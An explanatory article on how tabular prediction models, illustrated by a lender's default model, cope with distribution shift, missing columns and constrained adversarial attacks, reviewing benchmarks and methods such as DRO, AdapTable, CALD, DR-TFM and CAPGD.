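A column of branch names can help a model make predictions for loans from a different branch. It shows which training loans came from the same branch, so the model can use it to tell patterns that hold at every branch from those that hold at only one.

There is a reasonable case for including the group column. Conventional models are validated on groups they haven't seen, so tuning favours settings that carry over to new groups even without that column. A foundation model that takes all the labelled rows as context has no such step. A lender would also know which branch made each loan and could use that information.

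The comparison is still uneven. Prior Labs tried the column on every family of models and found that only its own and TabFM gained from it. But it tested the conventional models only with their default settings, and it acknowledges that the tuned and averaged versions, which are the ones TabPFN-3.5 has to beat, might have gained too. Prior Labs also used the Elo gains to choose how to present the column to each model, so some of the improvement may be specific to these datasets. The result on temporal data is unaffected because the models received no extra column there.

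Five of the ten people who wrote *Beyond IID* also contributed to TabPFN-3.5, and one of the ten co-wrote RealMLP, its strongest conventional competitor in the benchmark's ranking. The benchmark's data and code are public, so others can check the results. But TabPFN-3.5's developers knew the benchmark well when they designed the model, so a test on new grouped tables by an unconnected team would be more convincing.

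### When columns disappear

A credit bureau may stop supplying a figure, or a new law may forbid a lender to ask for one. Feature shift is a change in which columns are available at prediction time. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *TabFSBench*, studied it on 12 tables, four each for yes-or-no outcomes, outcomes with several classes, and numerical outcomes. They trained each model on all the columns and then removed some from the test rows in four ways:

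1. They removed one column at a time.
2. They removed several columns, starting with those most closely related to the outcome.
3. They removed several columns, starting with those least related to it.
4. They removed random sets of columns, up to 10,000 different sets for each number of columns, and averaged the results.

They measured how closely a column is related to the outcome by its Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and captures straight-line relationships.

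A trained model still needs a value in every column, so Cheng and colleagues filled each removed numerical column with its average from the training data and each removed categorical column with its most frequent value. If the three example loans were the only training data, a lender that lost its income and term columns would enter an income of $66,333 and a term of 36 months for every applicant. A decision tree would then send all applicants down the same branch at every node that splits on income.

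Models tended to lose more performance when the missing columns were more strongly correlated with the outcome. Across the sets of removed columns, the sum of these correlations had a correlation of 0.74 with the loss in performance, so a straight line accounts for about 55% of the variation in that loss. Removing a weakly correlated column sometimes improved performance. The sum is a crude measure of the columns' importance because it counts the same information twice when two removed columns duplicate each other, and it misses columns that matter only in combination with others.

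On the four yes-or-no tasks, accuracy changed as follows. The figures are percentages of each model's original accuracy, not percentage points.

| Columns removed | XGBoost | CatBoost | TabPFN | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −7.6% | −3.5% | −4.8% | −2.4% |
| 40% | −21.8% | −10.5% | −11.8% | −6.2% |
| 60% | −26.1% | −15.5% | −16.5% | −10.7% |
| 80% | −32.8% | −23.8% | −23.5% | −18.5% |
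| 100% | −37.5% | −33.2% | −30.9% | −27.1% |

A model whose performance drops more can still be the better choice. When 40% of the columns were missing, CatBoost had lost more accuracy than the plain network but still ranked 4th of 24 models, while the network ranked 7th. The contrast was greater on the numerical tasks, where CatBoost's error rose by 64% and the network's by 8%, yet CatBoost remained first and the network was tenth.

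Cheng and colleagues conclude that models that do well with all their columns also tend to do well with some missing, but their rankings support this only for some kinds of task. The rank correlation between the ranking with all columns and the one with 40% missing is 0.97 on the numerical tasks, 0.81 on the tasks with several classes, and 0.14 on the yes-or-no tasks. On the yes-or-no tasks, ModernNCA dropped from first place to last and XGBoost from third to 23rd. A lender predicting default has a yes-or-no task, so it would learn little from the ranking on complete data about which model to trust when columns go missing.

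TabLLM, a language model that reads each row as text, lost only 8% of its accuracy on the yes-or-no tasks when every column was removed. Once every cell holds a filled-in value, all the rows of a table are identical, so a model can only give them the same answer. Either TabLLM made little use of the columns in the first place, or the removal worked differently for a model that reads text.

XGBoost's heavy losses may also depend on filling in the missing values, which bypasses the default branch that each split uses for empty cells. These defaults are informative only if some training rows also lacked the value, so leaving the cells empty would not necessarily help a lender whose old records were complete.

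The datasets are another weakness. Rubachev and colleagues found leaks in at least two of the 12, on electricity prices and eye movements, and another, on iris flowers, has only 150 rows and four columns. The benchmark covers only missing columns. A trained model doesn't use new columns that appear later. A column that keeps its name but changes its meaning, such as an income field that switches from yearly to monthly figures, could do more damage than a missing one, because nothing in the table would mark the values as wrong.

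Cheng and colleagues also trained models on only the remaining columns. These consistently did better than models trained on all the columns and then given filled-in values. Part of the loss therefore comes from the mismatch between training and use rather than from the missing information. A lender that knows a column is about to disappear can avoid that part of the loss by retraining without the column.

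## Which methods reduce the loss?

No special training method has reliably beaten a well-tuned ordinary model on tables from a new population. The clearest gains have come from collecting more data on that population, such as a missing column or the outcomes of a few hundred cases. Methods that focus on the worst-served group have also raised that group's accuracy a lot, though not in every test.

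Each method works only if something stays the same between the old population and the new one. For the lender entering Florida, the options are:

| Approach | What the lender needs besides its old labelled loans | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Train for the worst reweighting of the old loans | Nothing | Florida resembles one of those reweightings |
| Train for the worst-served group | A group for every old loan | The risk of each kind of application within a group |
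| Train for what several domains have in common | A domain for every old loan, with at least two domains | The link between the outcome and some summary of the row |
| Correct for a new default rate | Unlabelled applications from Florida | The mix of applications among defaulters, and among repayers |
| Use a model pretrained on drifting data | Dates | The way in which the data drift |
| Add a missing column | That column for old and new loans | The risk of each application, once it includes the column |
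| Add labelled loans from Florida | Some Florida outcomes | Florida itself, until the next update |

### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training rows. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead considers a whole set B of possible populations and minimises the loss on the worst of them:

minimise over θ the maximum over Q in B of E_Q[ℓ(f_θ(X), Y)],

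where θ stands for the model's weights, ℓ is the loss on one row and E_Q is the average over population Q. B usually contains every population that reweighting the training rows can produce, up to some limit. In one version, CVaR-DRO, the worst case is simply the average loss on the hardest rows, for example the hardest 10%. In loan data, those rows may include careful borrowers who defaulted because they fell ill, and no amount of attention to them will teach the model to predict illness.

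Group DRO narrows the set B to mixtures of known groups. If L_k(θ) is the average loss in group k, the objective becomes

minimise over θ the maximum over k of L_k(θ).

Training alternates between two steps. The first multiplies each group's weight by exp(η · L_k), where L_k is the group's loss and η is a small constant, then rescales the weights to add up to 1, so groups with high losses gain weight. The second adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss.

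Suppose the lender can choose between two models with these invented error rates:

| | Salaried | Self-employed | All, if 10% are self-employed | All, if 50% are self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 40% | 13.0% | 25.0% |
| Model B | 18% | 25% | 18.7% | 21.5% |

Ordinary training in a state with few self-employed applicants favours model A, and Group DRO favours model B. Model B makes fewer errors overall only where more than about 35% of applicants are self-employed, but its shift gap is much smaller. Moving from 10% to 50% self-employed raises its error rate by 2.8 points, against 12 for model A. With two groups, the change in error is the change in one group's share multiplied by the difference between the groups' error rates. A method can therefore shrink the gap by making more errors on the easy group. Neither model's figures would hold if self-employed people in Florida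 defaulted for different reasons.

### Looking for what stays the same

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) points out that any method that trains on several domains and predicts in an unseen one has to assume that something carries over. For example, a lender with no data from Florida has to assume that something it learned from other states also holds there. Many of these methods treat a model as two parts, one that turns the row into an internal summary, or representation, and one that turns the representation into a prediction.

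Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to learn a representation for which the same final classifier is the best one in every training domain. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) train an extra network to predict the domain from the representation, and train the main network to make that prediction fail. The hope is that a representation that doesn't distinguish between training domains, such as Ohio and Texas, also won't distinguish them from a new one, such as Florida.

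IRM's assumption is that some hidden cause C has the same relation to the outcome everywhere. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023), which credits the assumption to Arjovsky and colleagues' 2019 work, writes it as

P_old(Y | C = c) = P_new(Y | C = c).

Making domains look alike does not guarantee that a model has found C. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) gives a counter-example that can be restated with loans. Suppose people repay exactly when their true credit score is at least 0, but the table records that score plus an offset of 1 in Ohio, 2 in Texas and 0 in Florida. Repayers have true scores from 1 to 3 in Ohio and from 0 to 2 in Texas, so their recorded scores run from 2 to 4 in both states. Defaulters' recorded scores run from −1 to 1 in both. Within each outcome, the recorded score looks invariant across the two states,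 and a cut-off of 1.5 classifies every training loan correctly. In Florida, where repayers' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, the same cut-off rejects three quarters of these repayers.

A more direct approach is to keep only the columns that cause the outcome and drop those that are only correlated with it, such as a branch's discount code. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) tests whether an algorithm can identify the causes by itself, using six TableShift datasets for which Nastl and Hardt had listed known causes. A rule-based classifier that looks for invariance across domains found more of the causes than the ordinary version on four datasets and as many on a fifth. It also beat random selection on four of the six datasets, compared with two for the ordinary version.

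A method that finds causes may still predict poorly in a new place. The experiment could not test this because it used the ID and OOD rows as its two training domains, which left no unseen domain. Dropping the columns not identified as causes also does not account for causes missing from the table, such as the finances of a borrower's employer.

### How the training methods did on tables

Gardner and colleagues included most of these methods among the 19 they compared on TableShift. They tested Group DRO, two more general forms of DRO, and six methods for unseen domains, including IRM and DANN. Five of the 15 tasks have only one training domain, so the six methods for unseen domains and Group DRO with domains as groups could run on only the other ten.

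Several methods had slightly smaller shift gaps than the ordinary models, but none eliminated the gap. They reduced it mainly by lowering ID accuracy rather than raising OOD accuracy, much as model B does above when the mix of applicants stays close to the original. Two methods designed for label shift often lowered both ID and OOD accuracy. The lender would have gained little from either kind of method.

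The comparison slightly disadvantages the robust methods. Gardner and colleagues built them on a plain neural network, so the performance gap with CatBoost is partly due to the network. In a smaller, exploratory test, combining robust objectives with stronger tabular networks did not change the overall result. Choosing every method's settings by ID accuracy also tends to favor those that sacrifice the least ID accuracy.

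Liu and colleagues found signs that the choice of data for tuning hyperparameters matters. In their WhyShift benchmark, DRO methods were competitive in three of the seven settings and fell behind in the others, and their results depended heavily on their hyperparameters. DRO and tree ensembles both improved substantially when tuned on labelled rows from Puerto Rico, the new population, instead of California. Methods for rare outcomes and for fairness, built on XGBoost, did about as well as XGBoost alone, and tuning them on the new population helped little.

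Results on other benchmarks are similar. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) reports that none of the ten methods in Wild-Tab or the 13 in Wild-Time consistently beat ordinary training. Wild-Tab has three large tables with numerical outcomes, but most of Wild-Time's data are not tables.

### Correcting for a new default rate

Once the lender has opened in Florida, it has applications from there long before it knows who repays. If only the default rate has changed, it can correct the model's probabilities without retraining:

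new probability ∝ p(y|x) · P_new(y) / P_old(y).

The lender multiplies the probability of each outcome by the ratio and rescales so the results add up to 1. In the earlier example of label shift, half the loans in the training data defaulted, and the model gives an applicant a default probability of two thirds. If one loan in five defaults in real use, the formula gives 2/3 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.267 for default and 1/3 × 0.8/0.5 = 0.533 for repayment. Rescaling then gives the correct default probability of one third.

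The lender doesn't know P_new(y), however, and has to estimate it from the model's own predictions. If the model is confidently wrong about many applicants, the estimate will be wrong too. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *AdapTable*, designed a correction that tries to limit this problem. It works on batches of 64 rows:

1. A small network compares the batch with the training averages, column by column, and uses the differences to adjust the model's confidence in each prediction.
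2. The method makes the most uncertain quarter of the predictions less confident still, and the most certain quarter more confident.
3. To estimate the new outcome frequencies, it divides each original prediction by the old frequencies, rescales and averages over the batch. It gives this average a weight of 90% and an estimate carried over from earlier batches a weight of 10%.
4. The final prediction is halfway between the adjusted prediction and its corrected version.

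No step changes the model's weights, so the method also works with boosted trees. Kim and colleagues tested it on six TableShift tasks. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on positive rows and the accuracy on negative rows:

| Task | Network | Network, corrected | CatBoost | CatBoost, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 53.2 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 65.5 |
| Voting | 76.5 | 78.4 | 80.4 | 79.6 |
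| Hospital Readmission | 61.1 | 61.7 | 63.4 | 65.4 |
| ICU Mortality | 56.3 | 65.9 | 81.4 | 82.6 |
| Childhood Lead | 50.0 | 69.2 | 50.0 | 62.8 |
| Diabetes | 55.2 | 70.9 | 65.0 | 74.2 |

Scores rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Six adaptation methods from earlier work, most of it on images, barely improved the network or made it worse.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with distribution shift. In Childhood Lead, 2.9% of the ID children have raised lead levels. A model that has learned nothing gives every child a probability of 2.9%, and dividing by the ID class frequencies turns this into 50%. The method would then estimate that half the new children have raised levels, when the true figure is 8.0%. Apart from changing the model's confidence, the method lowers the threshold for a positive prediction from 50% to about 15%. That would probably raise balanced accuracy even if the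 population had not changed, because balanced accuracy gives the few positive children as much weight as all the others. The main comparison doesn't include a model whose only change is a lower threshold.

The formula can also make predictions worse when the estimated frequencies are right. In the earlier advertising example, the overall default rate rises from 15% to 25%, but applicants with low incomes still default 30% of the time, so the model's 30% was already correct. The formula raises it to 45%, and AdapTable, which goes halfway, still gives 37%. Concept shift causes the opposite failure, where the formula doesn't correct predictions that have become wrong. If a large employer closes and the applications look the same as before, the model's predictions don't change, so neither does the estimated default rate.

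### A foundation model that expects drift

Tabular foundation models are usually pretrained on tasks whose test rows come from the same process as the labelled rows, so pretraining includes no examples of a changed population. Helli and colleagues changed how TabPFN is pretrained.

TabPFN is trained on artificial tables generated by random causal models. In each causal model, every variable is a weighted combination of its causes, passed through a simple function, plus noise. Some variables become the table's columns and another becomes the outcome. Helli and colleagues added a second random causal model, which takes the date as input and changes a few of the weights in the first. In one table, for example, the effect of income on repayment might weaken a little each year. Their version of TabPFN is trained to predict outcomes in later periods from labelled rows in earlier ones. After about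 30 million such tables, it has learned to detect a trend and continue it.

Helli and colleagues tested the modified TabPFN on eight artificial and ten real datasets, predicting later periods from earlier ones. On the artificial data, it reached 75.4% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for the best competitor. On the real data, it reached 73.6%, compared with 71.2%, but its ROC AUC was nearly the same, at 0.822 against 0.820. Its probabilities also matched the observed frequencies more closely. Its in-distribution accuracy on the real data was slightly lower than that of the unmodified TabPFN, at 81.4% against 82.2%.

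The difference between artificial and real data is unsurprising, because the shifts in the artificial sets were stronger on average and real changes are less regular than a smooth drift in a few weights. The real tables were also small, partly because Helli and colleagues had to subsample the larger ones.

In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested the drift-resilient model on their 14 shifts. It lowered OOD accuracy by an average of 1.4 points across all 14 and 2.2 points across the seven harmful shifts, all of which remained harmful.

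This is a poor test of the model's intended use. Five of the seven harmful datasets come from images or text, and the three on which the model did measurably worse are all image datasets. Their shifts involve changes such as artistic style or the background behind a bird, not gradual change over time. The test is better evidence that the model does not solve distribution shift in general. A lender with several years of dated loans would learn more from the ten real datasets, where the gain was small.

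### An alarm instead of a repair

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a lender should first find out whether its model is failing. Their method for detecting failure, CALD, needs no outcomes for the new rows. It relies on the observation that a model can be made to contradict its own predictions more easily on unfamiliar rows than on familiar ones.

The lender sets aside some labelled old loans as an "anchor" and collects a batch of 128 new applications. CALD then briefly retrains the last layers of the foundation model to predict the anchor loans correctly while contradicting its original predictions for the new applications. If the new applications resemble the old loans, these two aims conflict, and the loss on the anchor stays high. If they are very different, the model can satisfy both aims, and the anchor loss falls. For a baseline, CALD runs the same procedure beforehand 50 times on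 batches of old applications. It reports a shift if the new anchor loss is below the 5th percentile of those results.

The table shows how often CALD responded correctly on the seven ordinary tables, by raising the alarm for a harmful shift or staying silent for a benign one:

| Table | Kind of shift | With TabPFN | With TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | Benign | 100% | 100% |
| Diabetes readmission | Benign | 8% | 0% |
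| Credit default | Benign | 0% | 76% |
| Census income | Benign | 98% | 42% |
| Bank marketing | Benign | 2% | 0% |
| Heart disease | Harmful | 71% | 71% |
| Forest cover type | Harmful | 100% | 100% |

Over all 14 datasets, Nguyen and colleagues found that CALD balanced missed shifts and false alarms better than 15 other methods. Its advantage is less clear on the five ordinary tables, where it raised no alarm for an average of only 42% of the benign batches with TabPFN and 44% with TabICL. One simpler method, which measures how far new rows lie from the training rows in the model's internal representation, raised no alarm for 59%, although it detected the heart disease shift only 47% of the time.

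Nguyen and colleagues prove that the chance of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the chosen 5% and K is the number of practice rounds. With 50 rounds, that is about 7%. The proof covers only batches from an unchanged population, so it does not rule out constant false alarms on bank marketing, where the population had changed with little harm. It also requires the lender to fix all settings in advance. For the results in the table, Nguyen and colleagues chose a learning rate for each dataset using rows they knew to be shifted, though they report similar average results with one fixed rate.

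CALD has no comparable guarantee of detecting a harmful shift. Its detection theorem applies to extreme shifts, and when Nguyen and colleagues checked the theorem's condition on ten datasets, none met it. They also exclude pure concept shift, pure label shift and adversarial rows from CALD's scope. Excluding concept shift is a serious limitation for tabular data, because concept shift caused most of the large losses in WhyShift. For example, a lender has to wait for outcomes to learn that the same kind of applicant has become riskier.

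### Missing columns and a few new labels

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause of an accuracy loss before choosing a remedy. Their income model, trained on 20,000 Californians, was 81.7% accurate in California but 71.4% in Puerto Rico.

To locate the problem, Liu and colleagues trained one model on Californian outcomes and another on Puerto Rican outcomes, giving most weight to people who could have come from either place. They then used a small decision tree to describe the people on whom the two models disagreed most, who were mainly college graduates in management, business, law, finance and education. These jobs depend on communication, so the team suspected that language was involved and retrieved a column on English proficiency from the census.

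With that column, and still no Puerto Rican rows in training, accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7%. Accuracy in California barely changed, at 81.8%, so the gap between the two places shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. All 22 methods tested did better in Puerto Rico with the new column, and the improvement was larger and more consistent than any from changing the method.

Adding the same column did not significantly improve results in South Dakota, where the Californian model lost 9.9 points. English proficiency probably explains little of the difference between those two states. A lender would likewise need some idea of how Florida differs before paying for new data. The new column also has to vary among the old borrowers, or the model cannot learn its effect.

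Liu and colleagues also added 250 labelled Puerto Rican rows to the Californian training data. They drew the rows either at random or only from the group on whom the two models disagreed, and tested both methods with five kinds of model. Rows from that group improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than random rows did.

A lender with 250 Florida outcomes may not be able to do the same. Locating the group also takes labelled rows from the new population, and Liu and colleagues had 4,000 target rows. They describe the case study as an illustration rather than a rigorous analysis. With only a few hundred outcomes, a lender might do better to draw them at random or use them to choose between models it already has.

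### Adapting a foundation model to its weakest group

Group DRO needs a group label for every training row, which a lender may lack or may not be allowed to record. In October 2026, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* introduced DR-TFM, which estimates the groups instead. The method assumes that the old and new populations contain the same groups in different proportions.

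The main version, GR, clusters TabPFN-3's internal representations of the training rows separately for each outcome, then applies Group DRO with each cluster as a group. It changes only 8,320 of the model's weights (0.016%), which control how strongly a new row attends to each labelled row. In a simulation where two small groups made up 10% of the training data, the median share of attention that new rows from those groups placed on their own group rose from 23% to 56% after adaptation.

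Another version, MS, uses clusters of training rows as separate sources. It generates predictions with the unmodified model based on each source alone, then trains against the hardest mixture of those predictions.

The tests define four groups by combining a characteristic with the outcome, such as self-employed people who defaulted. The mean score is the average of the four groups' accuracies, and the worst-group score is the lowest of them. The mean differs from ordinary accuracy because it weights every group equally. The earlier figures for TabPFN in Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan are also averages of this kind.

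| Method | Groups during training | Mean, five tables | Worst group, five tables | Worst group, new state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | None | 72.9% | 46.0% | 64.3% |
| TabPFN-3, unchanged | None | 73.8% | 47.9% | 64.2% |
| TabPFN-3, ordinary fine-tuning | None | 73.9% | 48.0% | 64.3% |
| GEORGE, a network with Group DRO | Estimated | 72.7% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| DR-TFM (GR) | Estimated | 79.3% | 72.6% | 68.3% |
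| DR-TFM (MS) | Estimated | 79.1% | 69.3% | 71.9% |

On the five tables, knowing the true groups added little. With the true groups, an ordinary network trained with Group DRO reached 71.8% for the worst group, and GR reached 73.7%. DRO without any groups helped far less, with the CVaR version scoring 45.6% against 44.7% for an ordinary network. Adapting TabPFN-3.5 in the same way raised its worst-group score from 49.3% to 71.5%.

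As with AdapTable, a model might raise both scores just by predicting the rarer outcome more often. Moving the threshold would test this, but none of the 30 competing methods does so. One of them fine-tunes TabPFN with extra weight on the rarer outcome and reaches only 48.4%, which is some evidence against this explanation. The two scores also don't show how many more loans the lender would refuse to applicants who would have repaid them.

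Correcting for label shift did not replace the need to use groups. DistPFN multiplies TabPFN's probabilities by the ratio of TabPFN's average prediction on the test rows to the outcome frequencies in the context. On the five tables, where training and test rows come from the same source, it lowered the worst-group score from 47.9% to 46.6%. On shifts between states, where the outcome frequencies may differ, it raised the score from 64.2% to 65.1%.

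DR-TFM lowered the worst-group score where the groups were already close together. GR lowered it from 77.0% to 70.9% within Massachusetts, and from 71.9% to 66.4% when a model from Massachusetts was applied to Michigan. MS also lowered both scores, but by less. GR's score in Michigan recovered when it used the true groups, so the clusters had probably picked out the wrong people. GR's performance also depended on the number of clusters. On the five tables, it scored 72.6% with two per outcome, the number an automatic rule chose, but 61.4% with eight. A lender that can't record the true groups couldn't directly check which of these cases it was in.

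## What counts as a valid attack on a row of data?

An applicant asks for $10,000 over 36 months at an interest rate of 1% a month. The monthly instalment follows from those three numbers. In the Lending Club data, Simonetto and colleagues write the relation as

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1),

where L is the loan amount, R the monthly rate and T the number of months. Here it gives about $332. Suppose the lender's model treats a lower instalment as safer. An attack that lowers the instalment to $222 and changes nothing else produces a row that no real loan could have. Choosing a term of 60 months also gives an instalment of about $222, and then all the numbers agree. A test that counts the impossible row as a success makes the model look easier to fool than it is.

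### The rules for a changed row

Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, distinguish four kinds of rule:

- Mutability rules state which columns the attacker can change. An applicant can misstate an income but can't set the interest rate. In the Lending Club data, the 19 inputs that the lender controls are fixed.
- Boundaries give the lowest and highest value of each column.
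- Types state whether a column holds any number, only whole numbers, or one of a list of categories.
- Relations link columns. The instalment formula is one, and another is that a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total.

Boundaries, types and relations are domain constraints because every real row obeys them. Mutability depends on the attacker, since a dishonest bank employee could change columns that an applicant can't. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* treats age and gender as fixed, partly on ethical grounds. A dishonest applicant could still lie about them, so security depends on whether the lender checks the entry.

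Some rules are approximations. Simonetto and colleagues set the boundaries at the most extreme values in the training data, which would rule out a real applicant with a higher income than anyone in that data. Applicants also rarely enter the instalment themselves, because the lender's software calculates it, and the relation in the benchmark approximates that calculation. Researchers can avoid this approximation by changing the original object, such as a malware file, and extracting its features again, but that takes more computation and needs special tools for each domain.

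With the rules written down, an attack becomes a constrained search:

maximise over x′: ℓ(f(x′), y)

subject to: d(x, x′) ≤ ε, x′ⱼ = xⱼ for every fixed column j, and x′ satisfies every domain constraint.

Here ℓ is the model's loss on the true outcome y, d measures the size of the change, and ε is the attacker's budget.

An attack can't ignore the constraints and repair the rows afterwards. In a 2021 paper, Simonetto and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard image attack, on a credit model. It fooled the model on 22% of the rows, but every altered row broke a constraint. They then used a solver to look for a valid row near each altered one. The solver found one within the budget for only 2.4% of the rows, and the model classified all of those correctly.

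### Why one distance is a poor budget

A pixel budget works because every pixel has the same scale. For tables, Simonetto and colleagues rescaled each column to run from 0 to 1, gave each category its own 0/1 input, and measured the straight-line distance between the original and altered rows. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses the same kind of distance with a budget of 0.5.

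If the scaling is also the same, this budget has odd consequences. In a table where incomes run from zero to $1 million, it lets an applicant overstate income by $500,000. Switching from self-employed to salaried is far over the budget, because it changes two inputs by 1 each, a distance of √2, or about 1.41. If the lender offers only 36 and 60 months, the term column contains just 0 and 1 after rescaling, so changing the term from 36 to 60 months is also over the budget.

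Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, propose measuring what a change costs the attacker instead. They point out that nobody can say whether replacing an Android phone with an iPhone is a "small" change to a payment record, but the attacker certainly has to spend something to make it. Their budget is

c(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where the cost c can be in dollars. Raising a value can cost more than lowering it, and the costs of changing several columns add up.

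The self-employed applicant from the first section had a default probability of 0.54 and needs both a forged payslip and a fake letter from an employer to get below 0.5. If the payslip, which adds $5,000 to the stated income, costs $100 and the letter costs $300, the attacker needs at least $400 to succeed.

A fixed budget still ignores what the attacker stands to gain. Somebody trying to get a $2,000 fraudulent payment through will spend more than somebody trying it with $200. Kireev and colleagues define the utility of an attack as its gain minus its cost, g − c, and assume that the attacker goes ahead only if the utility is at least some margin τ. When the gain doesn't depend on the changes, this gives each row its own budget:

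c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ.

With a margin of zero, the $400 forgery is worthwhile if the loan approval is worth $1,000 to the applicant, but not if it is worth $250.

The defender has to guess these costs, which is the weak point of this approach. Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower bound is enough, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. But even a lower bound requires knowing how the attacker would make each change. In their data on card payments, they let the attacker change only three columns (card type, email domain and device), for which they could describe a method and estimate its cost. They also avoided columns that depend on one another, so their experiments don't test rules like the instalment formula.

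### Does the change have to be hard to notice?

TabAttackBench, the benchmark by He and colleagues, is built around the idea that a good attack is hard to notice. It uses four measures, and lower values are better for the attacker:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Proximity | Distance between the old and new rows, such as √(sum of (x′ⱼ − xⱼ)²) |
| Sparsity | Number of columns that changed |
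| Deviation | Share of altered rows that count as outliers |
| Sensitivity | Sum over numerical columns of \|x′ⱼ − xⱼ\| / sⱼ, where sⱼ is the column's standard deviation |

Sensitivity gives more weight to changes in columns that normally vary little. If incomes have a standard deviation of $50,000, overstating an income by $5,000 adds 0.1 to the sensitivity score. If the number of late payments has a standard deviation of 0.5, changing it by one adds 2.

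Deviation uses the Mahalanobis distance,

√((x′ − x) V⁻¹ (x′ − x)ᵀ),

where V records how the columns vary together. Suppose loan amount and instalment have a correlation of 0.95. Raising both by one standard deviation gives a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0. Raising the amount and lowering the instalment by the same amounts gives 6.3, although the straight-line distance is identical. With two columns and a 5% significance level, the cut-off for an outlier is about 2.4, so only the change that goes against the usual pattern counts as one. The measure therefore picks up some broken relations between columns, but it knows only about correlations and not about exact formulas.

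He and colleagues applied five attacks from image research. On the Adult census data, the three that limit the change to each column separately (FGSM, BIM and PGD) turned nearly every row into an outlier. The other two, C&W and DeepFool, keep the total change small and produced outliers in 14% to 46% of cases. Against neural networks, PGD changed about half of the categorical features, while the other attacks left them almost unchanged. Adult's eight categorical columns are encoded as 99 binary inputs, and a valid row can differ from the original in at most 16 of them, two per column. If "half" refers to the 99 inputs, as the paper's wording suggests, PGD's rows were invalid.

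None of the four measures checks this. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, the source of the measures, lists three further properties: fixed columns stay unchanged, values stay within a feasible range, and related columns stay consistent. It assesses these by inspecting individual examples, and TabAttackBench doesn't score them.

A loan officer never sees the original row, so keeping the altered row close to it may not make the change hard to notice. The officer might notice an odd combination of values or a conflict with other documents. Of the four measures, only deviation comes close to capturing this. If the decision is fully automatic, nobody looks at the row.

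Kireev and colleagues treat detection as a cost to subtract from the attacker's expected gain. Simonetto and colleagues think a change should still be hard to notice wherever people review decisions, and cite research with a major bank in which manual checks could stop an attack. But they acknowledge that nobody has compared the proposed measures of how noticeable a change is with human judgement, so a low score is still weak evidence that a reviewer would miss the change.

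### When a change is an improvement

An applicant who pays off a credit card before applying submits the same row as one who falsely claims to have paid it off. Only the false claim is an attack on the model, so a rule based only on the row can't distinguish the attack from a real improvement in the applicant's finances.

Simonetto and colleagues assume that the altered row keeps its original outcome. Kireev and colleagues explicitly don't require this and count any feasible change that achieves the attacker's goal within budget as a threat. Their definition makes sense for fraud, since a payment with a stolen card is fraudulent whatever email address comes with it. It makes less sense for credit, where many changes to an application also affect repayment.

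The 60-month loan illustrates the difficulty. It lowers the borrower's monthly payment by about $110 but raises the total from about $11,960 to $13,350. The true risk could rise or fall, and the data don't show what this borrower would have done with the longer loan. A benchmark that scores the new row against the old outcome may therefore count a correct prediction as an error. Niewzwaag and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing the terms of the loan. More generally, a column should be open to attack only if the attacker can change the entry without changing the thing it describes.

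### CAPGD follows the slope

An attacker who follows a neural network's slope towards a higher loss has to avoid breaking the constraints. Simonetto and colleagues turn each constraint into a penalty that is zero when the row obeys it and grows as the row moves away from obeying it:

| Rule | Penalty | Example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) | 12 open accounts, 10 in total | 2 |
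| a = b | \|a − b\| | Instalment of $222 where the formula gives $332 | 110 |
| a is on a list | Distance to the nearest item | 48 months, where the lender offers 36 and 60 | 12 |

If two rules must both hold, their penalties are added together, and if either will do, the smaller one counts. The attack then maximises

ℓ(f(x′), y) − sum of the penalties.

Their first version, C-PGD, rarely succeeded. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues suspected that it took steps on a fixed schedule whether or not they were working, didn't check the constraints along the way, and always began at the original row, where it could get stuck. Its successor, CAPGD (constrained adaptive projected gradient descent), works as follows:

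1. It runs from two starting points, the original row and a random point within the budget.
2. At each step, it moves up the slope of the formula above and pulls the row back within the budget if necessary. It also carries over part of the previous step, which smooths the path.
3. It repairs the row by recalculating any column that a rule defines exactly. If the term has changed to 60 months, the instalment becomes $222.
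4. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps brought an improvement, or if the best result hasn't improved since the last checkpoint and the step size hasn't already been cut.

The adaptive step size comes from AutoAttack, the standard attack on image models. The repair is specific to tables. Removing it clearly weakened the attack on the Lending Club data but made no real difference on the other three datasets. Because the repair comes after the budget step, it can push the row back over the budget, so a final check is necessary.

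CAPGD fails completely on one of the four datasets, which describes botnet traffic and has 360 relations between columns. In their earlier paper, Simonetto and colleagues attributed a similar failure of C-PGD to the number of penalties. Each penalty has its own slope, and when hundreds of slopes point in different directions, the attack has no clear direction to follow.

### MOEVA searches without a slope

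MOEVA, from the 2021 paper, needs only the model's predicted probabilities. It is a genetic algorithm, so it keeps a population of candidate rows and improves them by mixing them, changing them at random and selecting among them. Each candidate has three scores to minimize: the probability the model gives the true class, the distance from the original row, and the total penalty for broken constraints.

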